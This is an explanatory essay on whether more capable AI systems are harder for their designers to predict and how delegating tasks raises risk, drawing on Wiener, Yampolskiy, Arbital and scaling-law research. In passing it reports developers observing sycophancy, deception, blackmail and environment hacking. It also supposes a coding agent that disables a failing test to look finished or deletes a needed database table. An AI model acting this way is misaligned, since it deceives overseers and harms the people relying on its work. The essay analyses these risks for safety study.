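# Whether more capable AI systems are harder for their designers to predict, and how delegating tasks to them affects risk

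## What the two claims say and the terms they need

The predictability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the extent to which people can anticipate what it will do and how well it will do it. Ordinary software is usually predictable because programmers write the rules it follows. An AI system's designers are the people and organisations that train a model or build a system around it, as distinct from its users. To train a large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots and coding assistants, designers adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model's output scores well on a large amount of text and exercises. They then run tests to find out what the model can do. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says training is more like growing something than building it.

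Two claims about AI systems often appear together. The prediction claim is that AI systems become harder for their designers to predict as they grow more capable and work with less human direction. The delegation claim is that the risk from AI systems rises as people hand over a wider range of tasks to them. Risk here means the likelihood of harm combined with its size.

An imaginary coding agent can illustrate both claims. An agent is an AI model with a goal and a set of tools, which takes a sequence of actions and reacts to their results. Suppose a company asks one to speed up a slow web page. The agent's designers would expect it to tidy a few database queries, but it instead writes a small program that computes the page's totals overnight and stores them. The page is now fast, and the solution is a harmless example of the prediction claim because nobody would have listed it in advance.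 The company then gives the agent the password to its live customer database and asks it to keep the whole site fast. The delegation claim is about the resulting change in risk, since an equally unforeseen step, such as deleting a table that looks unused, could now destroy records that customers need.

Yampolskiy (2019) makes the strongest version of the prediction claim in *Unpredictability of AI*, which offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. Amodei makes a weaker claim about existing systems, which he calls "unpredictable and difficult to control". He lists behaviours that developers have seen in them, including sycophancy, deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking the software environment. He also argues that if AI behaviour is so hard to derive from first principles, pessimists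 should be less confident in tidy arguments that AI must end up seeking power.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) states the delegation claim most plainly, concluding that risks to people grow as users cede more control. Mitchell and colleagues sorted product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports by the human values at stake. They judged that more autonomy magnifies an existing weakness for some values, such as accuracy, and increases both benefits and risks for others. They argue from cases and don't give accident rates. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) links capability to delegation. It assumes that people entrust more capable systems with more general and consequential tasks, so failures become more severe, but its experiments don't measure this.

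### What a designer may want to predict

The word "predict" covers several different jobs, which the coding agent again helps to tell apart.

| What to predict | The question for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Next action | Which command will it run next? |
| Final result | Will the page load faster when it stops work? |
| Abilities of a future model | Will next year's model, which nobody has trained yet, be able to rebuild the whole site? |
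| Disposition | If switching off a failing test would make the work look finished, will it do that? |
| Failure | On which requests will it fail, and with what damage? |

A system can be predictable in one of these respects but not in another. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preprint since revised, gives the example of a classification program that puts the same label on every item. Anyone can predict its next output, but predicting when that output will be wrong requires working out the correct label for each item, which is the problem the program was meant to solve.

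The reverse also happens. Someone watching a chess champion play a beginner can predict who will win but not which moves the champion will make. Writers on AI safety call this combination Vingean uncertainty when it applies to a more capable machine. People sometimes want it. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech may hope for surprising wording, provided the speech offends nobody and sells the product. Amodei reports a similar split from inside a laboratory, where more computing power and more training tasks bring predictable gains in nearly every cognitive skill that developers can measure, but the way a model generalises from its training has repeatedly baffled them.

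### A definition of unpredictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns the idea into a quantity. In its simpler version, for a system without memory of earlier requests, the definition reads:

$$\text{unpredictability} = \min_{\hat{p}\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,S\big(\hat{p}(V \mid i, s, u),\ v\big)\right]$$

*V* is the outcome being predicted, which may be correctness, safety, response time or anything else measurable, and *v* is its actual value. The letters *i*, *s* and *u* stand for the task, the system and the user, which a forecaster may know about beforehand. The predictor, p̂, assigns a probability to each possible outcome. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which penalizes the gap between forecast and outcome in such a way that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities. 𝔼 is the average penalty over all the tasks, users and chance events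 that may occur. *F* with the subscript *b* is the family of predictors that someone can build within a budget *b* of computation, memory, time and data, and "min" selects the best of them.

Unpredictability is thus the error of the best forecaster within the budget. The full definition also includes the whole history of earlier interactions and allows the outcome to be any distance in the future, so it covers both a chatbot's reply a second from now and the test scores of a model that does not exist yet.

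There is no single number for how unpredictable a system is, because the budget is part of the definition. The forecaster may be a person, the system itself (many models can attach a confidence to their answers) or a separate program trained on past test results. In a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics, software agents had to find rewards in a simulated space. Researchers forecast which agents would succeed at which tasks and measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result. For the same agents, the error depended on the forecasting method. Always predicting the most common outcome gave an error of 0.453, using the overall success rate gave 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate gave 0.176. A statistical model that also used the features of each task, such as the size and distance of the reward, reduced the error to 0.148.

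People do not always use the information they have. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites a study in which people's ratings of a question's difficulty predicted fairly well whether language models would answer it correctly, although people were poor at spotting the models' mistakes in practice. So when designers say a model surprised them, someone with the same data might still have been able to predict the behaviour with more effort.

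Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more data or better analysis would remove it, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness that no forecaster can remove. Suppose a coding agent fails on every project that uses an outdated programming language and succeeds on all others. Its failures look random to anyone who has not noticed the pattern, but this uncertainty is epistemic because it disappears once someone does. Aleatoric uncertainty can arise because language models commonly pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A forecaster with unlimited computation could in principle predict a fully deterministic system without error, but the necessary computation is usually unavailable. If the outcome involves real chance, some error would remain even with unlimited computation.

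### The arithmetic of a coin flip

The size of that remainder is easy to work out when a task either succeeds or fails. Let *p* be the true probability of success and *q* the forecast. With probability *p* the task succeeds and the squared error is (1 − *q*)²; otherwise it fails and the squared error is *q*². The expected error is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term (*q* − *p*)² measures the forecaster's error, which better information can reduce to zero. The forecaster cannot change the other term, *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, its maximum, 0.21 at 70%, and about 0.01 at 99%. If a forecaster says 99% when the true rate is 70%, the overconfidence adds about 0.08 to the 0.21, for a total of about 0.29.

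The remainder is zero at both 0% and 100%, so a system that always fails is exactly as predictable as one that always succeeds. For this reason, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends weighing predictability against performance and never pursuing it alone. The preprint also describes six self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. If each journey counts as either a success or a failure, someone who knows only the average faces an error of about 0.23 with any of the six. But one system's outcomes depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map could forecast most of its journeys well. People can use such a system safely by keeping it to stated operating conditions, in this case straight roads.

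### Fixed tasks and assigned tasks

These numbers show that the prediction claim is ambiguous. "Harder to predict" may refer to the same tasks as before or to the tasks that people give the system now. The table uses invented success rates for an older and a newer agent to show how the two readings can give different answers. The figure after each success rate is the error that even a perfectly informed forecaster would make.

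| Task | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of skilled human work | 50% (0.25) | 99% (0.01) |
| Ten hours of skilled human work | 2% (0.02) | 50% (0.25) |

The newer agent is far easier to predict on one-hour tasks but harder to predict on ten-hour tasks, because it has an even chance of completing them, while the older agent was almost certain to fail. If users gave one-hour tasks to the older agent and, impressed by its successor, move on to ten-hour tasks, the prediction error is 0.25 both before and after the upgrade. The agent has improved a great deal, but the outcomes of the tasks users assign are no more certain, and each failure wastes more work.

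There is some evidence that more capable models are easier to predict when the task stays the same. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, put messy data into a standard format. Accuracy rose from 52% for the smallest version to 69% for the largest. The error of an outside predictor fell from 0.144 to 0.125, and the error of the models' own confidence scores fell from 0.122 to 0.096. These gains in predictability were modest, and the tasks were short and simple by present standards.

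Some evidence suggests that users give harder work to better models. Anthropic compared the jobs people gave to Claude Code, its coding agent, with freelance job postings, and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% on average over the seven months to April 2026. Over the same period, users shifted towards work that the agent carries out from start to finish. However, price is only a rough measure of difficulty, and not every measure rose steadily. Anthropic also found that the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks and the new users brought different work.

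Users' choices of task also affect the success rates. Anthropic estimates that Claude succeeds at 70% of tasks that require less than a high-school education and 66% of those that require a college degree. A forecaster who knew only these rates would have nearly equal errors on the two groups, 0.21 and 0.22. But users presumably delegate the college-level tasks they expect Claude to manage, so the rates are weak evidence of how it would do on college-level tasks picked at random.

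### Capability, self-direction and authority

The delegation claim needs a few more terms. Capability is what a system can do at its best, measured by the difficulty of the tasks it completes. Self-direction, which most of the literature calls autonomy, is the degree to which a system chooses its own steps without a human deciding or approving them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision and grades it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper illustrates these roles with one agent, using the same model, tools and request each time. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. When the user is a consultant, the agent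 draws up the plan and does the work, pausing to ask for comments. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that a system can have more self-direction only if outside direction is less frequent or weaker.

Delegation means giving a system a task, along with the authority and access needed to do it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that delegating also assigns responsibility for the result, as well as dividing up the job. A person who is free to refuse a job becomes answerable for it by accepting, but *The Start Button Problem* (2025) observes that a program can neither accept nor refuse, so delegating to one is entirely one-sided.

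Authority is what a system is permitted and technically able to change in the world while it works. It can be narrow and short-lived. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an owner who allows an agent to trade up to 50,000 dollars between two set times. The important question about authority is often whether anyone can undo its use. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, makes the same contrast between an agent that commits code to a repository, where staff can restore the earlier version, and one that issues commands to a chemical plant.

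Each of the three can change without the others changing. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator, so it has much self-direction and hardly any power to act on the world. Another agent may have many tools and still ask its user before each important step. Zheng and colleagues note that firms have long treated employees this way, since someone may be fully able to do a job and still need approval first. Their company rated a data-engineering agent as highly capable and deliberately gave it less freedom than its rating would have allowed. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions and give it more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic believes that the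 models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

In practice the three tend to rise together, and some studies measure them together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Mitchell and colleagues use a scale that runs from a model whose output has no effect on the surrounding program to one that writes and runs new code. A step up that scale can add both freedom to choose and power to change things. Before blaming the model for a rise in accidents after switching to a newer agent, a company would have to check whether it had also dropped an approval step or widened the agent's access.

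## Predicting the actions of a system more capable than its designers

People were already debating in 1960 whether more capable machines are harder to predict. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture printed that year in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed the popular belief that a machine cannot be original because nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build. But machines work much faster than people think, so the makers may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished. He compared the makers to a driver whose car has hit a wall by the time he reacts.

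Wiener's example was a draughts program that learned. A simple program scores every legal move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a weight the programmer has chosen, and plays the move with the highest score. The learning version also reviewed past games and changed the weights to those that best matched winning play. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had picked the factors but not the final weights, and Wiener concluded that such methods leave designers without a working understanding of many steps in the machine's decisions. As a result, people may step in too late. The owner of an automatic bottle factory set to maximum output can switch it off at any time, but may be bankrupt before learning there was a reason to.

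Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in *Science* four months later. He had written a draughts program that, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, began beating him quite early on. In extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) granted that computers had become far faster and more complex than Wiener foresaw, but still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

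Samuel and Wiener could both be right, because Samuel was writing about where a machine's behaviour comes from and Wiener about whether anyone can work out that behaviour in time. Everything Samuel's draughts program did followed from its rules and the games it had learned from, yet Samuel knew those rules and still lost to it. His argument is weaker for present-day language models, because their designers choose a training method but do not write the rules that result.

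### The chess argument

Computer chess later supplied a more exact argument. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, and a short chain of reasoning shows that they could not have known all its moves in advance:

1. Suppose one of the programmers could name, without help, the move Deep Blue would make in any position.
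2. That programmer could sit down against any opponent, ask at every turn what Deep Blue would play, and play it.
3. The programmer would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. None of the programmers could play that well.
5. So none of them could name its move in every position.

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the former reference site Arbital, states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who noticed that authors get stuck when they try to write about minds greater than their own. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of Arbital's material on this subject.

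The programmers could still have guessed most of the machine's moves, since many chess positions have an obvious recapture or only one legal reply. But if a good player guesses each move with 90% accuracy, and the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%. The few missed moves also matter disproportionately, because a stronger player gains its advantage from moves the weaker one would not have chosen.

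Yet Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to expect it to win. This is another example of Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets stronger, people become more sure of the final result and less sure of the next move. Under the earlier definition, unpredictability is high if the outcome *V* is the next move and low if *V* is the winner.

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is highly intelligent if one cannot predict his moves. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any given position he would predict the same move for either player. His belief that Kasparov is better must therefore be a belief about who will win.

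A commenter in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that there is nothing special about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A coin isn't intelligent, yet we can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads without being able to predict any single toss. This is a good objection, but a variation on the chess example answers it. An opponent could pick each move by lottery, using the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your forecast for the next move would be the same against either opponent, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a decent chance against the lottery player. If Deep Blue made a move you thought unlikely, the move would probably be stronger than you realized, whereas the same move from the lottery player would probably be a blunder.

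The forecast of a total over many coin tosses comes entirely from the forecasts of the single tosses, but the forecast of a Deep Blue game's result also uses the knowledge that some process is selecting moves because they lead to a win.

### Simple games and rich domains

None of this applies to noughts and crosses. The game is small enough for people to learn perfect play, so even the best possible machine can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. People may still be unable to predict whether the machine will open in the centre or in a corner, but either opening leads to a draw against such a player. Wiener made the same distinction in 1960, when he contrasted noughts and crosses, which has a complete theory, with chess, draughts, war and business competition, which then did not.

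*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich for people if the possible strategies are too many and too irregular for them to find all the best ones, and if their knowledge of how the domain works does not let them firmly rule out particular events. Chess on paper meets the first condition but not the second, because the rules make it certain that no pawn will move backwards. A real chess game between two people meets both, because the players have options besides the legal moves. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of these, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referee and switching pieces while nobody is looking. *Rich domain* therefore ranks real-world noughts and crosses as richer than the abstract version of Go, a board game with vastly more positions.

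Deep Blue's programmers were confident that it would win by playing chess because it could do nothing else. A coding agent with internet access can approach a task in many more ways, so someone may correctly predict that it will finish the task without foreseeing what it does along the way.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee all its possible strategies. In the strong form, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. For example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand running river water over its surfaces, but would not understand a drawing of an air conditioner, because air conditioners rely on facts about the world that nobody knew yet.

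Yampolskiy quotes an argument for expecting surprises from more capable systems, because human psychology is complicated and has often turned out to have unexpected weaknesses, and because people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth. But some domains are understood well enough to set firm limits. Chemists know why no ordinary chemical reaction turns lead into gold, and greater intelligence would not change that. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that the laws of physics can exclude some futures even if dominant AI makes most predictions less reliable.

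An agent can surprise people without being more capable than them. It may be worse than them overall but search a part of a large space of strategies that they find hard to think about. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. So a surprising action is not good evidence that a system has become more capable than its designers, and designers who are still more capable than their system can't assume that they will foresee what it does.

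### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turns the chess argument into a proof by contradiction about a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If someone could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict the system's decisions.

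The proof is sound if making the same decisions as the system requires being equally smart. But it shows only that each person will fail to predict at least one decision, which may be a different one for each person. It does not show that most decisions are unpredictable, or that the unpredictable ones are dangerous.

Being able to make the same decisions as a program also doesn't always imply being as smart as the program. A designer who owns the program can predict its decision by running a copy on the same input, which doesn't make the designer any smarter. Arbital allows for this by stating that people lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid".

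Running a copy is less useful outside a board game. The copy needs the same inputs as the original, including how other people and programs respond to its actions, and the same random draws if its choices involve chance. If the designers let the copy act on the real world, it has already done what they wanted to predict. They can run it in a simulated world instead, but the forecast is then only as good as the simulation. The designers also can't tell whether an action is good just by knowing it in advance, as someone who sees the air conditioner drawing early still doesn't know what it is for.

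A reader commenting on Arbital's article pointed out that a person with enough time could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its calculations on paper. The reader accepted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, but doubted that speed alone makes a machine more intelligent. If a chess computer examines 100 million positions a second and takes three minutes over a move, a person checking one position a second, without sleeping, would need about 570 years to reproduce that move. Whether the computer is smarter or only faster makes no difference to an opponent waiting for the move, or to a designer deciding whether to stop the computer. The objection limits the claim about intelligence but does not affect Wiener's claim about time.

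The proof does not rule out statistical prediction either. Yampolskiy says that forecasters can do better than chance and that his result only limits how well they can do. He offers a rule of thumb, without measurements to support it, that the more intelligent a system is than the person predicting it, the more it will surprise them.

His proof covers a system that is already more capable than everyone, whereas the prediction claim is about a gradual rise in capability. A gradual version of the argument is that an agent chooses well because it has an accurate internal model of its surroundings, and a forecaster has to match whatever parts of that model affect the choice. A better model therefore gives the forecaster more to match. This is plausible once the agent is more capable than the forecaster, but doubtful before then. A chess master can often guess another strong player's move more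 easily than a beginner's, because a beginner may blunder in many ways. An improving system may therefore become easier to predict until it overtakes the forecaster, and harder after that.

### Predicting the result requires knowing the goal

People could predict that Deep Blue would win because they knew it was playing to win. Its programmers had written the rule it used to judge positions. If people hadn't known its goal, they could have predicted little about the result, even if they were confident in its ability.

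Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a chess machine is playing to win, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a design fault makes it play to lose. Suppose also that, ignoring draws, a weak machine gets the result it is playing for in 60% of games and a strong one in 99%.

| | Weak machine | Strong machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it wins | 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 58% | 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89% |
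| Share of its losses in which it was playing to lose | 14% | 92% |

The forecaster can be more confident that the strong machine will win, but no amount of extra strength will raise that confidence above 90%. As capability grows, the remaining uncertainty about the result comes mostly from uncertainty about the machine's goal. A weak machine that loses has usually just played badly, while a strong one that loses was almost certainly trying to lose.

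Wiener gave the same warning, writing that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time should be sure that its purpose is what they really desire and not a "colorful imitation of it". One of his examples was a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring rules of the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the country does not survive.

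Some writers hope to predict results with less information, for example by using instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as energy. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Arbital's contributors imagine finding an enormous alien machine. Someone who recognised superconducting cables in it could guess that they were for moving electricity efficiently without knowing the electricity's purpose, but people deciding whether to switch the machine on would want to know that purpose.

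The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggests that people can forecast the long-run future by working out the values of the first superintelligence's creators, because a sufficiently powerful system would rearrange the world to fit those values. This method works only if the creators succeed in giving the system their own values.

### Whether prediction is more basic than alignment

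In an essay for an Open Philanthropy competition, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment, which means building AI systems whose values match people's. They start with a target set of acceptable outcomes, such as all futures in which humanity survives or, more modestly, all conversations in which the system does not lie. To make a system safe, its designers have to know whether running it will lead to an outcome in the set. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the prediction problem.

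Deep Blue's designers only needed to know its goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider several meanings of "goal" and argue that designers of general AI can't rely on the same approach under any of them. If "the system wants *X*" just means that it tends to bring about *X*, designers can't know the goal unless they can already predict the behaviour. If the system picks up its goal in training, they may be wrong about what it picked up. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze and then covers the ground in red once it has access to paint. Writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but they see no sign that developers can build general AI that way.

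This is a strong case against taking goals for granted. It does not show that the prediction problem is unsolvable, because Vinge's principle concerns predicting exact actions, not predicting whether an outcome falls in a target set. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety does not require predicting every output.

They therefore add a separate argument, which starts from the claim that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a fairly simple procedure could tell for certain whether a system would ever choose to do harm, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn the outcome of its own deliberation in advance. That would contradict the starting claim, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

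The weakest point in Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is the premise about self-prediction, which they defend as intuitive and do not derive from anything more basic. A chess program can predict with certainty that its next move will be legal before it compares any moves, because it considers only legal ones. If designers could exclude harmful actions in the same way, the system could predict that it would not take them and still have to choose among the remaining actions. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would probably answer that nobody knows how to list the actions to exclude for a flexible system in the real world. That is a serious engineering difficulty, but it doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

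The essay concedes that its argument does not rule out predictions that are merely probable. People often predict their own decisions with fair confidence, such as, in one of the essay's examples, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The essay therefore concludes that *provably* safe AI seems impossible.

They also doubt probable predictions because of the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system. A controller for an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI and need as much checking. But how detailed a model must be depends on what it has to control. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking the air molecules. Yampolskiy himself cites work on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by fixed rules. In that work, the physicists Israeli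 and Goldenfeld found that some automata are predictable on a larger scale even though their detailed behaviour can't be predicted without simulating every step. Complexity alone therefore doesn't rule out predicting the safety of an AI system, though nobody has shown that it can be predicted in this way.

### What undecidability rules out

Another argument for the prediction claim comes from computer science. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this for every program and every input.

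No method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a method existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the result is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the result is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of the method's prediction, so the method is wrong.

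Rice's theorem extends the result from whether a program stops to any question about what a program computes, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how Alfonseca and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in 2021. Their example is an AI system that runs whatever program it receives and starts hurting people if that program stops. A method that could judge the safety of every AI system would have to judge this one, which would solve the halting problem, so no such method can exist.

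Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the result proves less than it seems to. By the same reasoning, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will always behave like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. Engineers choose which program to build, so they don't need a method that works on every program. For example, a program that repeats a step exactly ten times and then ends will certainly stop. Designers can also use a cautious checker, which approves a program only if it finds a proof that the program is safe. No theorem rules out such a checker, which will reject some safe programs but never approve a dangerous one.

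Undecidability also has little to do with capability, since even a program with no intelligence can be hard to predict. A few lines of code can search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding one. Knowing whether this program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. The undecidability theorems concern programs with unlimited time and memory, but one can find out whether a program will stop within an hour by running it for that long.

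In practice, what designers can prove about a system depends on the kind of system they want and the property they are trying to prove. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever says a system is safe. They note that a language model with an external memory can in principle carry out any computation, so it falls outside the restricted class of programs for which proofs are easy. Proofs about the software around the model are more realistic. Designers may be able to prove that an agent stops after 100 steps, or that the program it runs in never passes on a command to delete a file. Proving that an agent will not mislead its user is much harder, because it requires a mathematical definition of misleading. A proof also depends on its assumptions about the machine. Arbital gives the far-fetched example of a noughts-and-crosses program that gets onto the internet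 by using its own transistors as a radio, which no analysis of the game's rules would have covered.

### Exact actions and results

In a rich domain, designers cannot predict every exact action of a system that outperforms them unless they run a copy of it under the same conditions. They may still predict most of its actions, and there is no proof that the ones they fail to predict are harmful.

The results of a more capable system's actions are not always harder to predict. Such a system is more likely to achieve its goal, so designers who know that goal and have limited the means it can use may predict the result better than they could for a weaker system. If they are wrong about the goal, the same capability makes an unwanted result more likely. Wiener's argument also applies to a machine that is merely faster than its designers, because it can finish its work before they have understood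 what it is doing.

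## Forecasting a model's abilities before it is trained

Developers deciding whether to train a new language model cannot test it yet, so they have to forecast its abilities from smaller or older models. They can forecast its average performance well, but often cannot forecast how it will do on a particular task.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Its loss is the average penalty for those predictions, and the penalty is small when the model gave a high probability to the word that came next. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is easier to picture. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

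The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, training text and computation. A common form of the curve, with *C* for the amount of computation, is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

*L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can know which word a writer will choose next. Developers estimate *a* and *b* from small models. If *b* were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation would remove about 11% of the avoidable loss, for both small and large models. Researchers call this kind of relationship a scaling law.

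To use the law, developers train a series of small models, fit the curve and extend it to the size they plan to build. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report that such curves fit dozens of measurements over several orders of magnitude with tiny deviations. They compare parameters, data and computation to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, since too little of one limits the gain from the others. They also argue that scaling laws make large models a safer investment, because a company can estimate in advance how much general improvement its money will buy.

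### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

The same paper, written mostly by Anthropic staff, warns that a model's abilities can be unpredictable even when its loss is predictable. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got it right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion, 80%. Someone who had seen only the smaller versions would have had little reason to expect this. Ganguli and colleagues compare the loss to the average weather over a season and a single ability to one day's weather, which varies much more.

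A model's loss can fall smoothly even while one of its abilities improves suddenly. Suppose one word in 10,000 of the text is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those words falls from 2.3 to 0.1 as the model learns to add. The average loss then falls by about 0.0002, far too little to notice on the loss curve.

Designers also can't forecast an ability they haven't thought to test for. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players then found ways to make it discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues say that a model's creators may be unaware of most of its abilities even after training, and that larger models tend to be harder to characterise than smaller ones.

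### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size do no better than random guessing, and larger ones suddenly improve. They called these jumps "emergent abilities". A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it hides gradual progress. They argued that a continuous score, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, would rise smoothly.

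The clearest illustration of their reply is a task with ten steps that all have to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting the whole task right is the product of the chances of getting each step right, as with guessing every move in a Deep Blue game.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

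A model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy on each step has learned a great deal, but it still completes only 11% of tasks in full. Raising step accuracy another 19 points, to 99%, increases full success to 90%. If designers tested the 50% model on 200 such tasks and counted only full successes, they would probably see a score of zero and conclude that it had no ability, even though counting correct steps would have shown steady progress.

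This explains some jumps, perhaps including the one in addition, where every digit of the answer has to be right. But it doesn't help a designer who cares about full success. A user who asks for a working program gains little from one with nine correct steps and a fatal mistake in the tenth. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, since the measure that matters in practice is often all-or-nothing.

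To forecast full success from the steps, the designer also needs a very exact forecast of step accuracy, because a small error about steps usually becomes a large error about long tasks. Suppose the designer expects 98% accuracy per step and the true figure is 99%. On a ten-step task, full success is 90% instead of the expected 82%. On a hundred-step task, it is 37% instead of 13%, nearly three times the forecast. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would weaken this effect.

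A continuous score also does not remove every jump. Snell and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The scores still stayed flat and then rose suddenly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a more recent review, concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

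### Predicting scores on particular tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study were a simple function of the loss, which would let designers use small models to predict the scores of larger ones. This was true for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell again, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve or had no trend.

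Small changes in the set-up also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, scores for one research project's models rose and fell with scale, while scores for another's followed a smooth curve, even though the projects shared some training text. The number of answer choices was one of several differences between the two set-ups. In another comparison, changing only the text used to measure the loss would have reversed the conclusion about which training data was better.

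Lourie and colleagues used models from two existing projects, and the largest model in one of them had only a billion parameters. Some of the irregularity also came from testing too narrow a range of models. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to follow no trend in one project because its models were too similar, but the trend was clearer in the other project, whose models varied more. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome these problems.

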